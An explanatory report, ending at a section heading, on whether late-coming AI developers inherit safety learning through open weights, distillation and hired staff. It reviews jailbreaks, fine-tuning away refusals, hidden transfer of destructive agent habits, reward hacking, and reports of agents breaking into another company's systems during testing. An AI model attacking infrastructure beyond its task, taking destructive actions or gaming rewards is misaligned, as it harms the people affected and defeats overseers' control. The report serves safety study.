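# Whether late-comer AI developers can skip the safety learning of earlier developers

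## What later developers can copy, and what safety learning consists of

Companies that build large AI models reach a given level of capability at different times. Later ones can get much of what they need by downloading model files, collecting other models' answers, and reading papers. Here, a *late-comer* is any developer that reaches a level of capability after others have, whatever its country or founding date, and an *earlier developer* is one that got there first. *Safety learning* is what a developer has learned about making its models safe. The question is whether a late-comer gets that learning along with the capability, has to do the work again, or goes without.

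Safety learning is spread across a model's weights, the software that runs around the model, papers, and the routines of a company's staff. Later developers can acquire capability by several routes, and each brings different parts of that learning, so a plain yes or no would mislead. A company that downloads a model gets its trained refusals but none of the monitoring, while a company that hires the engineers who built the monitoring gets roughly the reverse.

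### Three channels

Late-comers can copy an earlier developer's work most directly through released weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The downloaded file contains everything that training put into the model, including dangerous knowledge and trained caution, but nothing that the developer kept on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, so the file that a late-comer starts from may already differ from the one the earlier developer tested.

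*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. What passes is mostly text. Much of this is ordinary practice: developers shrink their own large models this way, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. *Adversarial distillation* is distillation from another company's model without its permission, which US developers accuse several Chinese companies of doing at scale. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice, lists four uses for a stronger model's outputs. A developer can have the stronger model

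- write new training examples,
- produce reasoning traces (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) for the student to imitate,
- clean errors and junk out of existing data,
- grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

When the stronger model only cleans or grades, the student never imitates its sentences, so the student is presumably even less likely to learn how that model handles dangerous requests.

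The remaining channel is published recipes and hired staff. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes differences in model performance to scale, shared techniques and proprietary techniques. Scale explains most of the performance at the frontier. Techniques matter more below it, where developers try to get good performance out of less computing power, and shared and proprietary techniques contribute about equally to reducing the computing power needed. A late-comer can read about the shared techniques, while the proprietary ones spread when staff change employers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that contracts and trade-secret law do little to prevent this, because they may restrict specific information but not the general know-how that staff take with them. Much of that know-how is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and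 from each other and which documents convey poorly.

It is hard to say how much of this moves between AI companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced job changes through about 535 million employment records. In 2022 the top tenth of receiving firms took 73.0% of the AI staff who moved, up from 55.8% in 2010. Yet only 72.6% of the firms in the best-connected tenth in the US stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in non-AI work, which suggests that an outside firm can enter the group by hiring. But the data stop in 2022, cover banks and carmakers as well as AI laboratories, and do not separate safety staff from other staff.

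### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities and not just the token that came out on top. For language models, write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<j}$ for the part of the answer before position $j$. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, summed over positions:

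$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<j})\,\log\frac{q(k \mid x, y_{<j})}{p(k \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $k$ indexes the tokens in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position in the training data.

This requires access to $q$. A company that sells its model through an API (an interface over which customers' programs send prompts) usually returns text and nothing else, and *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the divergence objective then becomes unusable. The copier does something simpler. It sends prompts, collects a sampled answer $\hat{y}$ to each, and trains the student to predict those answers:

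$$L_{\mathrm{text}} = -\sum_{j}\log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss a developer would use on answers written by people. Setting $q$ to 1 for the sampled token and to 0 for all the others reduces the divergence to this loss.

Suppose that at the start of its reply to a borderline question, the teacher gives 80% probability to a word that begins an answer and 20% to a word that begins a refusal. Four times in five, a single sampled reply will be a helpful answer, with no sign that a refusal was possible. Sampling the same prompt many times would recover the ratio, but a copier with a limited number of queries will usually prefer new prompts. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) found that a single output from its translation models held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability mass for German to English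 and 2.3% for Thai to English. The figures for a current model would differ, but a single output would still lose information about the teacher's probabilities.

Text alone also leaves out the teacher's internal states, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It often leaves out the full reasoning trace, which many US developers hide, and it doesn't show how the teacher would have answered prompts that nobody sent.

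None of this has to reduce capability much. Kim and Rush found that training on the teacher's text worked better than matching its word probabilities for English-to-German translation, and about as well for Thai-to-English. The losses appear in behaviour outside the training prompts. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the data on which a student learned to match its teacher's probabilities. After one adjustment to its output bias, the student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, because it had learned from the small probabilities of being a 3 that the teacher gave to images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked a little like a 3.

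Something similar seems to hold for refusals. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small teacher models to refuse whenever certain trigger words appeared. They then trained students on ordinary questions, without any examples of the rule. In the most favourable case, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The same student trained on the teacher's text refused 1.5%, the same rate as the untouched base model. Over all students and triggers, the averages on this data were 31.0% and 1.3%. But both methods passed on the teachers' knowledge of a science benchmark equally well, with an average gain of 4.81 points each.

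This is limited evidence, because the models were small, most runs used a single random seed, and a planted trigger is much narrower than ordinary safety training, which shapes replies to a whole range of requests. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students do pick up a teacher's general tendency to accept or avoid harm to people when a task conflicts with human welfare, so some trained behaviour can be passed on through text.

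### Four parts of safety learning

*Trained behaviour* is safety built into the model's weights, mainly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *System-level safeguards* are protections outside the weights, such as classifiers that flag dangerous prompts or answers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. *Published methods* are the papers, tests and reports from which anyone can learn how to build both. *Organisational practice* is a company's routine of setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, having people attack its models before release (red-teaming), releasing them in stages, and responding when something goes wrong.

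OpenAI's use of its Preparedness Framework is an example of organisational practice, the least tangible of these. The document is a *safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI first released it in December 2023, well before the company's models came near the dangers it describes. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the assessment and a security incident earlier in the year led to a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on larger runs, and delays to parts of the release. Any company can adopt the text of such a framework, but it is harder to copy the practice of holding back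 a commercially valuable model.

### One request in two settings

Suppose someone asks a closed service, like the one around Astra, for a working attack on an undisclosed flaw in a popular web browser. OpenAI describes the layers of that service, but not the exact order of every check.

Developers also make organisational decisions that limit misuse before a user sends any request. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI therefore planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, so ordinary customers would be using a more restricted product.

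OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. This trained behaviour depends on a system-level safeguard, since something outside the weights has to supply the flag.

The model should then refuse. The user may try a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activations, are meant to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. Later, offline detection looks for abuse that the live checks missed, and the company can act against the account. Any jailbreak that testers find goes into a regression test, which checks that it still fails. Published methods helped the engineers know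 what to build, rather than acting at any particular step.

The same person could instead download an open-weight model of the same ability to a rented server. The model still refuses at first, but no company is reading the traffic or able to flag an account, so the user can keep trying jailbreaks. If the developer shipped a filter with the weights, the user can switch it off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. The user can also fine-tune the refusals away, or download one of the thousands of copies already modified this way. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

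The developer also cannot repair a mistake in copies of a model that others have downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's organisational practices could affect those copies only through the decision to release the model.

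As a partial exception, some evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that safeguards last longer when a developer filters a whole scientific field out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. That approach is hard to apply to the browser attack, because offensive and defensive security use much of the same knowledge.

A late-comer that builds on downloaded weights starts from this second setting, whatever its intentions. It inherits the model's refusal training but can lose it through further training, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. It must build or borrow everything around the model.

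### Two opposing expectations

One expectation is that copying a model spreads its capabilities but not its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the large laboratories' industry body, says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities while learning little, if any, of their source's safety training. Both publishers have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and the Forum's brief reports no tests of distilled models. The expectation is still plausible, because a copier picks prompts for the skill it wants, the text it collects may carry little of the source model's conditional behaviour, and the classifiers stay on the earlier developer's servers.

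The opposing expectation is that late-comers learn safety more easily, because others have already made the mistakes. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the episode to build a test with decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. A later developer can read about this and build a similar test without first causing such an incident. Open weights also help, because they let outsiders do safety research on near-frontier models, as Casper and colleagues note of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

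OpenAI's example, though, shows a company learning from its own accident, not from another company's. Some of the expense is also unrelated to learning. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra's tool use for misaligned actions has a "significant compute cost", and a late-comer that knows how to build such a monitor still has to pay to run it.

The two expectations can both be right about different parts of safety learning, but they are hard to test. CNAS points out that measuring what distillation adds to a model's capability would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which outsiders cannot do. Measuring what it adds to safety would require the same comparison. If a late-comer's model complies with dangerous requests, the earlier developer's caution may not have carried over, or the late-comer may have had the methods and chosen to spend its money elsewhere.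 A bad test score is consistent with both explanations, so one also has to know what the company had access to and what it did with it.

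## Experiments on whether a student model learns its teacher's safety

Researchers can make this comparison on small open models by measuring how often a student complies with harmful requests before and after training it on a teacher's outputs. By autumn 2026, these experiments had covered enough cases to show roughly when a student picks up its teacher's caution and when the training reduces caution the student already had.

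### The first imitation models

Cheap imitation of other companies' models became popular with Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built in March 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. Alpaca learned to answer like an assistant, but it did not get OpenAI's content filters. The researchers withdrew the public demo soon afterwards, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of their own filters.

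Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested imitation models more carefully in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. They also wrote less toxic text than the base models they were built on, which suggested that a late-comer might gain some caution without doing its own safety work.

But raw models have no refusal training to lose. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model that already refuses harmful requests makes it more willing to answer them, even when the new data are harmless. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this fragility as well documented and cites later work that traces it to shallow safety training, which mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. If whether a model refuses depends largely on its opening words, fine-tuning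 it on thousands of harmless examples that go straight into an answer could plausibly make it refuse less often.

Most of the 2026 experiments use student models that already refuse harmful requests, as a late-comer would if it built on an open-weight chat model. Distillation can make such a student safer or less safe, so the early finding about toxicity is a poor predictor of how distillation will affect its safety.

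### Copying the refusals themselves

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model learns caution from its teacher's refusals. The study aimed to fix a known weakness in safety training, which concentrates on English, while harmful requests succeed more often in other languages.

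The researchers trained three open chat models on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, only four of which were in the training set. GPT-4o judged the replies. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts. The students' rates were as follows.

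| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

With all the replies, every student got worse. Llama's change was within the noise over repeated runs, but Gemma's was large each time and averaged 19.7%. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

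The most likely cause is that o1-mini often gave a subtler response than a refusal. A model classified about a third of the replies as what Zhang and colleagues call boundary responses, such as a careful discussion of a controversial historical event or a cautious reply to an unsafe roleplay. These examples pair a harmful-looking prompt with paragraphs of engagement, so a student that copies them may learn to engage without learning where o1-mini would have stopped.

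Training on only the simple refusals, which made up 57% of the replies, left Llama and Qwen safer than they had started. Gemma still became less safe, but by less than half as much as when it was trained on all the replies. This is decent but preliminary evidence that a student can learn to refuse from its teacher's text alone. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which by itself might have done less damage.

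All three students lost between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points on a test of grade-school mathematics, and removing the boundary responses did not reverse the loss. Changes in safety varied between models in Swahili and Javanese, neither of which appeared in the training data. Qwen produced fewer garbled replies but more unsafe ones, while Llama became slightly safer in both languages.

Refusals seem to transfer more reliably when the student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities and the two models are closely related. Guo and colleagues used this approach to repair chat models that harmful training data had compromised. They trained the damaged model to match the original's probabilities on harmful prompts, and to match its own current behaviour on ordinary tasks to preserve what it had learned. In tests on three model families, this restored most of the refusals and usually kept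 the task skill, though it worked less well when the repair used a different prompt format from the harmful training.

That repair needs the original model's weights, so a company copying a closed service cannot do it.

### Distilling on harmless questions

A company that copies a stronger model for its skill has little reason to send it harmful prompts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a student's refusals in that case. It used three teacher–student pairs, each with a larger chat model teaching a smaller one from the same family. Both models in each pair already refused harmful requests. The students trained on a public set of harmless instructions and learned equally from reference answers and the teacher's full probabilities.

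This was a much richer signal than a closed service provides, and the teacher could refuse harmful requests. But the questions were harmless, so it had no reason to refuse. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for the Llama student, from 11.6% to 19.6% for the Gemma student, and from 17.7% to 30.8% for the Qwen student. On SORRY-Bench, another test, the Gemma student's compliance rose from 16.0% to 51.4%.

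Those figures come from training in the chat format, where special markers show which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. The researchers also trained students on the same material without the markers, then tested them in the chat format. This did less damage. On HarmBench, Qwen's score barely changed (17.8%) and Gemma's reached 14.3%, though Llama's rose to 29.8%. The students also improved less at following instructions.

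The researchers then looked at the models' internal activations. At a given layer, they averaged the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the normalised difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The vector $r$ is the direction along which the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. A cosine similarity of 1 between a student's direction before and after training means that training left it unchanged. Students trained without markers scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Students trained in the chat format scored 0.53 (Gemma), 0.54 (Qwen) and 0.75 (Llama), and in Gemma the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrank by more than half. So training in the chat format changed how these students represent harmful requests, as well as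 how they answer them.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that chat models link their refusals to the chat markers, and that training on thousands of harmless answers in the same format overwrites this link. They think the student's format matters more than the teacher's. This account is hard to accept as it stands, because most of the damage in their own experiments disappeared when only the teacher or only the student used the markers, and Llama was safer when one model used them than when neither did. The format clearly matters, but the reason is still uncertain.

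Much of the loss may have little to do with having a teacher. When the researchers trained Qwen on the reference answers alone, in the chat format, its HarmBench compliance reached 31.9%, about the same as with distillation. But Llama's compliance was 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one. On the whole, distillation on harmless data looks like another instance of what Qi's group found in 2023, that further training tends to erode refusals unless something in the data maintains them.

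These numbers may not hold for a late-comer's model. The students were small, the researchers trained only a small add-on to the weights (a method called LoRA), and the data were general instructions rather than the code and mathematics that a late-comer would mostly want.

### Copying the reasoning behind a refusal

A student model might do better if it learned the reasons for a refusal instead of only imitating it. *Deliberative alignment*, a method from OpenAI researchers, is based on this idea. A developer gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then deletes the policy, filters out bad examples, and trains the student on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Because the student doesn't see the policy, it has to learn to recall the relevant rule by itself.

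Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* with seven teachers and six students. Most of the teachers were themselves distilled models from DeepSeek, and the students had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training data included harmful prompts from many categories.

Some safety did pass from teacher to student. The success rate of an automated, multi-round jailbreak attack fell from 68% to 18% against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, but only from 88% to 68% against a 1-billion-parameter Llama student. The two students had different teachers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the student's size or the teacher made the difference.

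Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but the students' safety ranking did not match their teachers', and the mismatch persisted after a further round of reinforcement learning. Weak teachers also reduced their students' general performance. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

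When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had once drawn an unsafe reply drew a safe one more than half the time. The students could refuse, but did so unreliably. To find where the remaining unsafe replies came from, the researchers compared each student with the same model before the training. On average, the two models' token probabilities diverged less on unsafe replies than on safe ones. The same pattern was clearer in the models' internal activations.

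The researchers used this to make the students safer. They picked the reply whose activations were least like the old model's, which reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, with some loss of general ability. These figures are a little less reliable because the same classifier filtered the training examples and scored the results. Still, a late-comer's own starting model seems to matter at least as much as its teacher, since training on the teacher's reasoning adds new behaviour without fully replacing the old.

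A company often can't do this with a closed US model because the model's reasoning traces are hidden. But the method is public, and open reasoning models can serve as teachers. In this case, a late-comer can get the safety learning from published methods, even though it can't get it from the closed model's outputs.

### Subliminal learning

In all of these experiments, the student's behaviour depended on what the data visibly contained. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that students can also acquire traits that a reader would not find in the data. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

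Their best-known experiment uses numbers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the steps. The researchers instruct or fine-tune a teacher to have some trait, such as a love of owls. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tune a student on the results. When asked about animals, the student tends to share the teacher's preference, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers and a filter had removed any explicit reference to the animal.

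Cloud and colleagues saw this when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting weights were independent. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, and a student with the same starting weights then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. Whatever inputs the student trains on, its step will not oppose the teacher's, and will usually move the student somewhat towards the trait.

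The reasoning is short if one measures imitation by squared error. Write $\theta_0$ for the shared starting weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for a model's outputs on input $x$, and $L_T$ for the loss that trains the trait. The teacher moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $d = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. To a first approximation, its outputs change by

$$f_{\theta_T}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \approx \varepsilon\, J(x)\, d$$

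where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives, which records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student now takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\right] d$$

To see whether this agrees with the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two:

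$$d \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x)\, d \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step lowers the trait loss $L_T$ by about this amount, unless the teacher's step did not change its outputs on the inputs $x$. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls.

The shared starting point matters because it means the same matrix $J(x)$ is used twice. It maps the teacher's weight change to a change in outputs, then is used in reverse to map the student's imitation of those outputs to a change in the student's weights. A student with different starting weights would have a different matrix in the second step, and if the two matrices are unrelated, the student's weights can move either with the teacher's change or against it.

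The argument holds for any trait, so $L_T$ could be the loss for refusal training. A developer that distils its refusal-trained model into a fresh copy of the same base should therefore pass on a little caution, even through arithmetic questions. But the theorem gives only the direction of a single tiny step, not the size of the effect after thousands of steps. It also assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full outputs and not just sampled text. It doesn't cover the students of Budathoki and colleagues, which differed in size from their teachers and so could not share their starting weights.

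### How much a shared base matters

Later work has tried to find out what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the signal sits mostly at a few rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the data work like a code that only a model with nearly the same internal structure can read. That would make a shared starting point essential and explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

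In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that this requirement is too strict. They used small research models with public training histories, which let them change one shared property at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, the data themselves, the size, or the architecture. The student picked up some preference for the teacher's preferred animal in every condition.

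Transfer through number sequences did not strictly require a shared base, but very little of the preference transferred without one. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 97% of the students trained on the teacher's numbers showed a stronger preference than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. For two different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Many of the strongest cross-model results required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

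A student that learns from the teacher's full probabilities can pick up a preference even when the two are different models. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the smaller controlled comparison same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal was fairly obvious, since the teacher gave higher probability to words about bears even where nobody had mentioned animals. Hinton's student learned to recognise handwritten 3s in a similar way. When the researchers removed animal names from the training loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

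Tang and colleagues also question whether the signal is as hidden as a code would be. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. How hidden the signal is probably differs from model to model.

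For a late-comer, the breadth of the data may matter more than any of this. In practice, developers distill models from ordinary prose and code rather than lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work in which traits passed between unrelated models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, and Tang and colleagues mention two groups who transferred preferences between model families through filtered text. So a company that trains its model on a broad sample of another model's answers might pass on some of that model's dispositions, even if the two models don't share a base.

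Nearly all of these experiments use preferences for animals, trees or colours. Those are very different from caution, such as declining to help with a weapon, so the experiments leave open whether a student also learns its teacher's caution. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that in such tests a student may have picked up only the concept of an owl, and not a liking for owls.

### Unsafe habits in agents

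*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports an experiment more closely related to safety, using agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, until it deleted things by habit. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe" or that named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

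The student attempted 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had violated the terms of service, where it could delete the account or do something reversible. The student's first action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama.

Part of this effect came from the format. The teacher wrote terse plans that committed to a single action, and a student that copies this terseness will sometimes commit to a destructive one. Dang and colleagues checked this with a control teacher that had learned the same tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion. Its student still chose destruction first in 6.9% of trials. They also built an environment where actions took effect and the agent could investigate before acting. There, the control student's rate fell to 4.9%, close to the original Llama's 3.2%, while the biased teacher's student stayed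 at 24.9%. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original Llama and 11.2% for the control student.

The effect is real but varies widely between training runs. The 35.5% average comes from three runs with results of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. With the Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the untrained Qwen, but one of the three runs ended well below the untrained model. An earlier version of the paper, which used only 20 test tasks, reported larger effects, and the revision withdraws two of its claims.

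Better filtering did not help. A second model that audited the plans found one suspicious case in 1,200, and removing it did not lower the average. Dang and colleagues suspect that the filter itself may have passed on information. It kept between 64 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 plans in each run and nearly all of the control teachers' plans, so the selection of tasks that remained could have conveyed information that no single plan contained. But with larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the student still picked up the habit. The researchers report that they could not identify what transmitted it.

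The students' default in unclear cases had shifted, but they mostly obeyed explicit rules. When a task forbade deletion, they deleted in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every configuration.

Good defaults can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to prefer reversible actions, and its students chose the reversible option in 82.7% of trials where the task called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Nobody had filtered the preference out of the data here, so the students may simply have imitated the teacher. The result is consistent with those on harm avoidance in *Imprinting*.

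Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and its students showed no trace of this conditional habit. They caution that this teacher had learned its habit more weakly than the other teachers, but Mansurov and colleagues got a similar result with their trigger words when students saw only text.

This difference matters because refusal is also a conditional habit, in which a safe model answers nearly everything and declines a narrow class of requests. Text on other subjects may pass on a teacher's general manner, such as a tendency to act rashly or carefully. But a student probably learns when to decline only if its data include some prompts that call for refusal, as they did for Zhang and colleagues and for Pathmanathan and Huang.

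If a teacher's refusals have been weakened, its students may inherit the weakness. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, pushed two chat models towards undesirable behaviour at several strengths and distilled students from them using only harmless data. When tested on 100 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, students in both model families had picked up the undesirable behaviour. In Llama-2 it appeared abruptly once the teacher had been pushed past a certain strength, which suggests that a developer could miss the problem if it tested only mildly affected teachers. A late-comer that distils from a model of doubtful origin therefore can't rely on reading the training data, and has to test the student's behaviour directly.

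### A test with DeepSeek as the teacher

All of these students were fairly small, and most of the teachers had an artificial trait. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, ran a test in July 2026 that was closer to commercial practice. The student was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the training data were about finance.

The trait tested was political censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model either refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China. Some people worried that a student would inherit this subliminally. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, reports that the teacher's answers to such questions lay seven standard deviations from what one would expect,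 while the student kept answering like the American model it had started from.

This is a single result about one trait, from a company that distils models itself. It is also what one would expect from the laboratory experiments, because the finance questions gave the teacher no reason to censor anything, censorship appears only under certain conditions, and the two models were built on different base models.

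CTGT's result is good news for companies that want to use Chinese models as teachers without copying their politics. It is less reassuring about safety, because a late-comer that copies a closed US model for its coding ability works under nearly the same conditions. If training on a teacher's answers about finance does not pass on its censorship to a student with a different base model, training on answers about code is unlikely to pass on the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The student would keep the caution of its own base model, minus any lost in the extra training.

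## DeepSeek-R1 and the safety of a fast follower's model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1 on the AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions, 71.5% to 75.7%.

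DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers and released them. R1 shows how well a late-comer's own safety training worked, and the smaller models show how distillation affects safety in practice.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules scored each answer for correctness and format. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ has score $r_i$ and the group has $G$ answers, its advantage is

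$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, the correct answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rewards covered only mathematics, code and logic, so nothing in this training taught the model to be careful with dangerous requests.

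To make R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of which were reasoning problems. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning questions with general ones, including 12,000 prompts about harmlessness. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, scored R1's replies to the harmlessness prompts for safety, covering both the reasoning and the final answer.

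This is a fairly ordinary way to do safety training, and a late-comer can learn it from papers. DeepSeek's report cites OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT for the general approach. How much R1 owes to the outputs of US models, if anything, is disputed, but the report describes this safety stage as DeepSeek's own work.

However, DeepSeek used the general prompts and their rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, at least partly for a technical reason. It found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without giving better answers. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward, and it applied the same limit to the safety reward.

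### DeepSeek's own safety tests

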